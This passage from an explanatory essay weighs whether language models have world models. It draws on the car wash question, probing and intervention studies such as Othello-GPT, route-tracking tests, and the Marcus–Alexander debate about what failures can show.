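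But the odd wording may explain why the distance attracts so much attention. Li and colleagues compared versions of the same question with strong, medium and weak cues across 14 models. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest, although the right answer was always the same. When the prompt also stated the missing fact, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry, all ten models in that test chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The models could evidently use the fact when the prompt included it, and their errors came from not supplying it themselves.

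### Whether the knowledge was there all along

After each wrong answer, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. With no other instructions, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it already knew the answer, because the follow-up question points directly to the mistake. Many people would find a flaw in almost any plan if someone asked about it that way.

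The answers with the STAR method are better evidence. That prompt didn't mention that a car has to be at the car wash, so this fact must have come from the model. The same is true of the "Short answer: Walk" reply, in which the model stated the fact a few lines too late to change its answer.

However, a conceptual world model has to be usable in new situations, and a fact that a language model produces only after the right instruction is not fully usable. A cognitive model, in Marcus's sense, would also have to record where this particular car is. Claude Opus 4.5's plan ended with a car going through the wash, so it had the general knowledge that car washes clean the cars that enter them, but its answer did not account for the car being at home. GPT-J had made a similar error with invented animals when it attributed hooves to horses but did not keep track of which animal was the horse.

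The answers alone can't show whether the model never represented the car's location or represented it but gave more weight to the distance. For this reason, Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour and suggest using their paired questions to examine the models' internal activity.

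## What has been found inside the models

To look for representations that a model's answers don't reveal, researchers examine its internal activity with probes and interventions.

### Reading and changing internal activity

Imagine a tiny language model whose internal activity consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. After texts about a full cup, the numbers are close to 0.9 and 0.2, and after texts about an empty cup they are close to 0.1 and 0.3. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

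score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The researchers train the probe by finding values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* that make the score positive for full cups and negative for empty ones. Values of 1, 0 and −0.5 would work, since they give 0.4 for a full cup and −0.4 for an empty one. The researchers then test the probe on new texts. In a real model, the activity at each layer consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the method is the same.

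If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about the cup. The model may still not use that information, because later layers could predict the next word without *x*₁. The probe may also have succeeded by memorising which words go with which labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels. If a probe learns the random labels just as easily, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

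An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. While the model processes a text about a full cup, researchers could change *x*₁ from 0.9 to 0.1 and let the later layers compute from the new value. If the model then writes that somebody refills the cup, it was probably using *x*₁. In a related method, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and measured how much this changed the model's performance.

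### The Othello experiment

Othello is a two-player game on a board with 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc, one using black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour, because later moves may have changed it several times.

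In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3". They did not give it the rules or the board. Each of the 60 possible moves was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

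On new games, the most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% of the time for the version trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

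Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for a network with random weights. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong on Othello-GPT but about 26% wrong on the network with random weights. Most of its accuracy must therefore have come from what Othello-GPT had learned, not from the probe working out the board by itself.

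The researchers intervened in a partly played game by adjusting the model's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black on E6. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Half of the edited boards could not arise in any legal game, so the model could not have memorised them.

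The linear probes had failed because they looked for the wrong thing. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) pointed out that Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn. It represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. When they trained linear probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. Editing the board also became much simpler:

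*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

Here *x* is the activity, *v* is the direction the probe associates with a label such as "mine", and α sets the size of the change. The table shows the average number of errors per board, counting both legal moves the model missed and illegal moves it included.

| Edit | Errors if the predictions had stayed the same | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a square on a possible board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
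| Changing a square on an impossible board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Changing a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

One objection is that the probes might be reconstructing the board from a list of legal moves, which reveals much of the board, and that the edits might only be changing that list. But different boards can have the same legal moves, so the list would probably not be enough to get 99.6% of squares right.

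In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, as Othello-GPT had. It is less clear how far this result extends to ordinary language. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that the interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its board representation, but calls the model a "fruit fly" experiment. The game has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and nothing is hidden.

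### Different routes to the same place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting legal moves is too easy a test of a world model. They describe a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

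Their own tests check whether a model tracks its location. For these tests, they trained models on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each set of directions starts with the trip's starting point and destination, then lists turns such as "north" and "east".

Suppose "east, north" and "north, east" both lead to corner A. *Sequence compression* measures whether the model accepts the same onward routes after both. If the model allows "north, west" after one but not the other, it fails for this pair, because it isn't treating the two sequences as leading to the same place.

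*Sequence distinction* tests whether a model distinguishes between sequences of turns that lead to different corners, A and B. Suppose a driver can go north from either corner, but can then turn west only after starting from A. A test of only the next turn would miss this difference. If five onward routes are possible only from A, and the model identifies two of them as such, its recall is 40%. If the model treats eight routes as possible only from A, and two of them are, its precision is 25%.

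| Routes used in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random routes | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from its activity. Yet the model rarely treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, a failure that a probe alone can't detect.

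Compression is a strict measure, since a single difference in the accepted routes counts as a failure. A model that has a correct map but makes occasional errors might therefore score badly. Vafa and colleagues checked for this by reconstructing the street map implied by the third model's routes. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

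The incoherent maps mattered when the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one, as if the driver had met a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid trips by the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. Trips in its training data averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly two thirds of trips would have had no detour, and a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the others. The model trained on random routes still completed 97% of its trips when half of the turns were random detours.

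Othello gave a similar result. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well at both compression and distinction, while the version trained on championship games did badly. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa suggests that random play exposes a model to bad moves that champions never make. This type of network therefore does not have to be incoherent. But ordinary text may resemble championship games more than random ones, because people write about a small and unrepresentative part of what could happen.

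The researchers also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1" and "Bob is in seat 2" lead to the same arrangement as "Ann is in seat 1" and "Cat is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either pair. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was 21%. The best score was 53%, from a Qwen 1.5 model. These models are from 2024 and earlier. The test asked for judgments about many separate statements, so the scores may partly reflect how the researchers asked.

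### A board or a collection of local rules

Even if Othello-GPT uses information about the board, it may not find legal moves the way a person who knows the rules would. It could rely on many local rules, such as "if A4 is empty, B4 is yours and C4 is mine, then A4 is legal". Some might hold only in certain kinds of position, but together they could cover almost every game. In a 2024 analysis cited in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), jylin04 and others found computations of this kind in an Othello model. Mitchell discusses such a collection of rules as a "bag of heuristics".

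Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this reading in their own experiment. If Othello-GPT always derived legal moves from the board, a correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first. Simple cues about a square's surroundings may be enough late in a game, when most squares are full and the empty ones are more likely to be legal moves. Editing the board still changed late-game predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to have used both the board and shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expected to find this mixture in neural networks.

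Vafa and colleagues tested what a model learns from a few new examples. They randomly assigned each Othello board a 0 or a 1, trained the model further on 100 examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. A model that represents games as boards should give the same label to any two games that have reached the same board.

On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. After learning from 20 million games, the model tended to group together boards with the same legal moves rather than generalise by board. When the researchers trained a model to output the whole board, it often produced one with some squares wrong but the correct legal moves.

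The same weakness appeared in a much simpler world, a line with two to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A listener could easily keep track of the frog. The models generalised well with two or three positions but worse with more.

These results can be partly reconciled with those from the probes. A probe trained on many thousands of positions can find the board among everything else in the model's activity, but 100 examples may be too few to indicate that the board is what matters. Training on moves also helped with other tasks that depend on the board. A transformer trained on moves learned to judge which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. The model had evidently learned a good deal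 about the board but didn't rely on it by default on a new task.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a model that predicts the movement of planets acquires Newton's law of gravitation. According to the law, the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* × *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly. Its *R*² was above 0.9999, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

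The researchers then trained the model to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of our solar system. A model that already worked with masses and distances should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. In a larger version with thousands of simulated systems, they used software to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple comparison program that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

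Three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did a smaller version of the task without further training. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training text. The prompt called the forces "outcomes", so the models first had to notice that the numbers fell with the square of the distance. The test therefore shows a failure to apply the law to unlabelled data rather than ignorance of it.

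Good predictions don't require the concept of force. Johannes Kepler accurately described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a transformer can learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on its design. The 2025 model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary tokens, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many earlier positions the model could use.

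| Earlier positions available | *R*² of probes for the shape of the ellipse | *R*² of probes for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

The model with the longer history was better at predicting positions far ahead, so training for accurate prediction may favour learning the ellipse over learning the force. Liu and colleagues used only probes, not interventions, and simplified the original problem. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model had found Newton's law. Over a short time step, a planet's acceleration is nearly proportional to its next position minus twice its current position plus its previous position, so someone with two positions and an accurate prediction of the third could estimate the force with simple arithmetic.

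### Places and dates

With games and orbits, researchers know the exact state of the world. Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to study, but researchers can probe them for measured facts. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Linear probes of the models' internal representations predicted the places' latitude and longitude with an *R*² of up to 0.91 and the figures' year of death with an *R*² of up to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark described these representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

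In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the test with fixed word vectors that need no language model. For one set, from GloVe, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Another set, from Wikipedia2Vec, has one vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can separate people or places that share a name.

| Source of the vectors | *R*² for latitude | Median error for places | *R*² for year of death | Median error for year of death |
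|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec articles | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Fixed word associations can thus provide much of the information that the probes found. For example, names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", while names of western places are closer to "purdue" and "anaheim". A probe can combine such clues to estimate a location, even though neither kind of word gives one.

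Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Simply predicting that every place was at its country's average position gave an *R*² of 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between real and predicted latitude was only 0.36 for Llama-2, compared with 0.25 for the Wikipedia vectors. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the probe predicted that continent's locations less accurately than their average would have, whichever set of vectors it used.

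The Wikipedia vectors had an advantage because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place, while Llama-2 had to infer it from the name. The results also don't show that Llama-2 lacks a map. Its error of 758 km is much smaller than one of 2,448 km, and it may have achieved this with richer associations or with something more like a map. The probes alone don't show which.

### Objects in stories, colours and categories

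To follow a story, a model must update the state of the things in it as the text goes on, whereas a list of places stays the same. Li and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas found that two language models carried at least weak information about the current state of the situation in artificial texts. Later work on ordinary language mostly studied unchanging facts, such as which box an apple is in. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) extends this work to the operations that put objects into boxes and take them out.

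*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) finds that large models keep track of things in stories more accurately than people do, and that both do worse as the situation gets more complicated. Further training on instructions improved models' answers to direct questions but not their tracking when they weren't asked about it directly, which suggests that they already had the ability. These results come from the models' behaviour, so they don't show how the models keep track.

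Researchers can use colours to compare the structure of a model's concepts with people's. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a study by Abdou and colleagues of the vectors that text-only models give to colour words. The similarities between the vectors partly matched the similarities that people see between the colours. A model could therefore represent orange as closer to red than to blue and still get the colour of a banana wrong.

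Patel and Pavlick tested whether GPT-3 could connect such a structure to something new. They showed it grids of zeros with a single 1 and gave it example answers for some directions, such as north and east. GPT-3 could then name the other directions, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that the usual answers were wrong. It also used examples of how computers encode shades of red to work out the codes for blues. These experiments relied on GPT-3's answers, so they are only indirect evidence about its internal structure.

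There is also evidence that language models represent categories geometrically. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on hierarchical concepts as part of the evidence that models encode the structure of meaning in a form that simple functions can read. The BERT vectors that predicted a word's depth in WordNet are another example. But Barenholtz's results suggest that such arrangements may partly reflect which words occur in similar texts. The experiment in which a language model recognised pictures of birds without training on the label "bird" is better evidence that a model can use a category.

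More recent methods don't require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activity down into separate features. Researchers used them to find thousands of interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, such as features for particular people and things. Some responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures, and researchers could change the model's behaviour by strengthening features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same core features represented a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate parts of the model turned the result into a particular language. This is some of the strongest evidence that language models have concepts and not just associations between words. However, a shared feature for "large" doesn't necessarily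 encode what large things can do.

### Physical quantities and properties

Research on physical properties has moved closer to everyday objects since 2025. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave language models measurements from physical systems and had them predict the next values. Some of the models' internal activity correlated with each system's energy, which was not in the input, and the correlation grew as the models received more measurements. The correlation with displacement, which was in the input, did not grow in this way, so the models had not simply copied the numbers. But a correlation with energy doesn't show that the models used energy to make their predictions.

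*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) studies nine sets of questions about everyday physics, such as whether an object floats or sinks. For most sets, the researchers pair each scenario with a similar one that has the opposite outcome, which helps isolate the activity that affects the answer. They included two worked examples in each prompt because the models' accuracy was too low without them.

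*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) examines whether models that control robots represent properties of household objects, such as mass and fragility. It separates three questions: whether a probe can read a property from the model's activity, whether the property affects how similar that activity is for two objects, and whether the robot's movements suit the object it is holding. A representation of fragility that only a probe can read does not help a robot grip an egg more gently than a tin. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) makes similar distinctions for geometry in design drawings, testing separately what probes can read, what models answer and what changes when researchers edit the activity.

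There is still little evidence from inside models about everyday objects. The probes that distinguished stable towers from unstable ones relied on information that was nearly visible in the pictures, and Li and colleagues' study of the car wash question measured only the probabilities of the answers. No study described here provides evidence about a cup, an egg or a car that is nearly as strong as the evidence from the Othello interventions.

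### What a representation has to do

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation of something. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five requirements from different theories and argue that language models meet all of them to a significant degree. The evidence is stronger for some requirements than for others.

| Requirement | Evidence that language models meet it | Weakness of the evidence |
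|---|---|---|
| The state carries information about the world | Probes for Othello boards, places and dates | Fixed word vectors carry much of the same information about places |
| The state affects what the system does | Edits to the Othello board change the predicted moves | The clearest case is a small model trained only on a game |
| The state plays a part in sensible reasoning | GPT-4's judgments about mops and pencils follow a causal theory | This comes from GPT-4's answers, not its internal activity |
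| The state's structure mirrors the structure of what it represents | Vectors for colour words partly match how people see colours | Similar patterns might come from word associations |
| The state arose through a process of selection | Training keeps changes that improve the model's predictions | It selects for predicting text, not for being right about the world |

Carrying information is the easiest requirement to meet. Smoke carries information about fire, but few people would say it has a concept of fire. Requiring that a state affect behaviour is more demanding, which is why interventions matter so much in this debate. Researchers have also used interventions to find representations of facts and grammar. For example, changing a model's internal activity from plural to singular after "I ate these" should make "apple" more likely than "apples".

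Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about the requirement about reasoning, which is closest to what Marcus and other critics want. They point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. A model could learn such rules without representing physical causes, such as why tea spills when someone tips a cup.

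## Whether failure can show that a world model is absent

Premise 2 of the argument from mistakes is that a system with a conceptual world model would not fail simple questions about objects and situations the way language models do. Marcus and Alexander argued about this in 2022, after GPT-3 gave strange endings to many of Marcus and Davis's stories.

### The exchange between Marcus and Alexander

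Alexander saw a recurring pattern in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds easy tasks it fails, a larger model then manages those tasks, and critics look for new ones. Besides the six retested stories, Alexander pointed to nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. *My Bet* credits GPT-3 with five to seven of them, depending on how strictly one grades the answers.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that larger models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think that this had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He thought larger models had learned from more and longer sequences of words, which helps with matching patterns but does not produce understanding. He cared more about whole kinds of failure, such as errors in physical reasoning or in keeping track of objects, than about the particular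 prompts that he and Davis had published. The newer GPT-3 still failed on one of those prompts, in which a lawyer's suit is stained on the day of a hearing but a stylish bathing suit is clean. It had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

Davis had also just found a new failure. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had recently raised GPT-3's scores on reasoning tests. GPT-3 wrote that a new cow must be born, which takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months. The question presupposes that a dead cow can come back to life, so the answer can be read in the same two ways as the answers to Lacker's nonsense questions.

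Davis objected that Alexander had retested only old failures and so would miss any new errors. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 prompts, and its successor fixes 20 of the failures but fails 15 prompts that the older model passed. Retesting only the failures would show 40% of them fixed, although the total number of passes rose by only five. The rerun by Davis and Marcus, which included old successes, found a net gain of about this size.

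Alexander replied that people have world models only in a loose sense, as messy habits of thought that at best come close to a tidy model. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. If these were the 15 prompts that Alexander had quoted, the scores correspond to 11 and 9.5 correct answers. He asked whether the child had a world model.

He also gave examples from adults. He once dreamed that his bride had missed their wedding and that he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests, which made sense to him until he woke up. The Soviet psychologist Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. Asked what colour the bears there are, the peasant answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

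The peasant probably wasn't failing to reason. He said he would believe an old man who had been there, so he seems to have rejected an exercise that required accepting a stranger's statements. The child is the better example, because it would be odd to say that a five-year-old has no account of what things exist and how they behave. However, Alexander did not report which questions the child got wrong. A child might fail the bathing suit question because nobody has told her what a court is, whereas GPT-3 was trained on plenty of text about courts, and its wrong answer included the statement that a bathing suit would not normally be appropriate.

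Alexander and Marcus also disagreed about what a world model is. Alexander thinks pattern-matching ranges by degrees from shallow to deep, and that world-modelling is among the deepest kinds. If so, a system that fails often can still have a world model, though a poor one, and premise 2 is false. Marcus means a structure of entities, properties and events that a system either builds or doesn't. He described the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as improvement with "zero qualitative change".

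The dispute was partly about models that did not exist yet. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion, a guess he called irresponsible, and argued that the failures of much smaller systems could not rule out success by larger ones. He was close to 50% confident that scaling would be enough. His argument leaves open whether GPT-3 had a world model, since a model's failures can still be good evidence about that model.

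### How the forecasts turned out

Marcus offered Alexander a bet about GPT-4. If it was basically the same design with more data, and OpenAI gave Marcus and Davis unrestricted access to it, Marcus predicted that they would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result, so the bet could not have settled their disagreement.

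Marcus would very probably have won. GPT-4 answered all 15 of the old prompts correctly, but it also chose a cup with no bottom to hold water. Marcus thought it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make GPT-4 fail. In February 2026, most models still got the short question about the car wash wrong.

Alexander published probabilities for several forecasts. Some of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

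| Alexander's forecast in 2022 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% |
| Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old | 66% |
| The first system that most people accept as AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
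| It will also do without the symbolic systems that Marcus recommends | 66% |
| It will also need no other major change of approach | 40% |

Models have improved enough to satisfy the first forecast, although its wording lets Marcus decide whether it came true. The second has three years left. By mid-2026 the best models rarely missed a constraint like the one in the car wash question, but even the best model failed nearly half of Wu and colleagues' questions about impossible plans. Nobody seems to have given those questions to ten-year-olds. The forecasts about AGI can't be graded until most people agree such a system exists.

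### Whether companies patched the published failures

Improvement on a published question means little if the developer has taught the model the answer. The economist Gary Smith suspected OpenAI of this in early 2022. In January he asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed, and got contradictory answers, including "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March GPT-3 advised against it. Smith then asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. GPT-3 wrote that there was no definitive answer, but the next day it chose the match. OpenAI had mentioned a team of about 40 contractors, and Smith concluded that they were correcting bad answers by hand.

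He later withdrew the claim. The contractors had helped produce training data for a new version of GPT-3. A reporter found no sign that they edited answers afterwards, and OpenAI denied employing anyone to do so. The new version had become the default, which could explain the change since January. Random sampling could explain the overnight change, since a reader who repeated the campfire question several times got a range of answers, one of which allowed either a match or a bat.

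Marcus raised a milder suspicion, that companies might add published failures to their training data. They keep that data secret, so outsiders can't rule this out, but they can look for its effects. A model that has learned only the published answers should still fail new questions of the same kind. Smith tried such a question by replacing the bat with a box, and GPT-3 again gave no definitive answer, though a single sampled answer is weak evidence.

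It is less clear how new a question has to be. In *Deflating Deflationism*, a philosophical paper on arguments against attributing minds to language models, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that changing the names in a familiar puzzle may not make it new enough. But they add that people's scores on reasoning tests also depend heavily on what they have seen before.

### Competence and performance

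Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. For example, a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Babies can know more about objects than their handling of them suggests. When psychologists staged puppet shows for babies, the babies looked longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, concludes that babies know about gravity even though they drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for it, and suggests that they drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

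Sometimes a failure persists after researchers remove an obvious obstacle to success. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts are wrong for speech. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar. As Firestone argues, this made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

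In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and give several reasons why a competent model might fail.

A model can fail a test of something it knows because the test also demands another skill. For example, researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Only the question requires the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding formats lowered scores on grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. The effect was largest for models with fewer parameters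 and less training data.

A model can also fail because it has done too little computation. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can process a text repeatedly before it answers. One test sentence describes someone putting glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars". After more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Someone who saw only the early answer might have concluded that the model lacked any representation of how containers work.

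A model can also have a working method and still fail because a competing process inside it interferes. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors until further training removed those memorised answers.

Given Hu and Frank's result, a large model that answers a question a small one failed may know more about the world, or it may only be better at handling the question's format. Alexander's retests can't separate these explanations. The result also makes it risky to infer, as Marcus did, that a small model failed because it lacked the knowledge.

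### How much a failure proves

Failures can still be evidence that a model lacks a capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a cautious form of this inference, in which failure on a task that the capacity should make possible lowers our confidence that the model has it. By Bayes' rule, the size of the drop depends on how much more likely the model is to fail without the capacity than with it.

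Suppose a system without a world model would fail 80% of Marcus's questions, and a system with one would fail 27%, as the five-year-old did. A single failure would then shift even odds to about 3 to 1 against a world model. A single success would shift the odds slightly more in the other direction, since the two systems would pass 20% and 73% of the questions. On these figures, GPT-3's score of 63% would be strong evidence for a world model, because it is much closer to 73% than to 20%. That conclusion depends on the assumed 80% failure rate. If a system without a world model could pass 60% of the questions by matching familiar patterns, GPT-3's score would hardly favour either side.

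Under the strictest form of premise 2, a system with a world model never fails, so one mistake proves that the model is absent. The child's mistakes show that this is too strict. Under a more moderate premise, many failures can still support a strong conclusion, but only if they have different causes. Ten failures caused by the same misleading phrase provide little more evidence than one.

The conclusion also depends on how precisely one defines the missing capacity. People often feel uncomfortable when they learn that one of their beliefs is false, but a system without that discomfort might still have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. It arises for world models too, since a system might represent cups and tipping without keeping the permanent record of entities that Marcus requires. Grzankowski and colleagues still accept that a catastrophic enough pattern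 of errors could be strong evidence against a capacity.

### Gwern's maxim

Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3 in 2020, wrote, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". People can easily do badly on an intelligence test on purpose, but they can hardly do very well by accident. In surveys, a few respondents answer yes when asked whether they have had a fatal heart attack. Boredom, humour or carelessness explains this better than the lack of a concept of death. The "yo be real" prompt illustrates Gwern's point, since a small change in wording revealed an ability that Lacker's questions had not.

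Taken literally, the maxim makes it very hard to refute a claim that a world model is present. After a hundred failed prompts, a defender can still say that the next one might work. Trying more prompts also makes a lucky success more likely. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

One user of AI Dungeon, a game based on GPT-3, asked how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each. The user needed 20 attempts to get the right number, which came in the sentence "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8." That is poor evidence that the system represented the plates. Another user then wrote the question as a numbered textbook exercise and got eight. This supports Gwern's point about prompts, though again it is only one answer.

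A forum post, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, lists other habits that exaggerate success. People retry until they get a good answer, cut off the text where it goes wrong, and share the interesting results. A reply argues that bad prompts distort results even more. Selection can make an answer that appears once in a hundred attempts look typical, but a bad prompt can make a normally reliable answer almost impossible to get, especially with greedy sampling. Reporting every attempt and setting would reduce the effect of selection and make a bad prompt easier to detect.

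A prompt can also supply the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, as Jo's follow-up question about the car wash did. So the claim that a model has some piece of knowledge can be tested only if its defenders say in advance what kind of help is allowed, and include similar questions where the hint would lead to a wrong answer.

Gwern did not apply the maxim absolutely in practice. He considered that a language model might be unable to do a task only after ruling out a badly written prompt, too little room for context, noisy sampling and trouble with tokens. He also described a GPT-3 failure that seemed real. When asked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, a task called parity, GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probabilities, however many examples the prompt contained. A sampled wrong answer can hide a right answer that was nearly as probable, but a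 persistent tie suggests that the model had no basis for choosing between the two.

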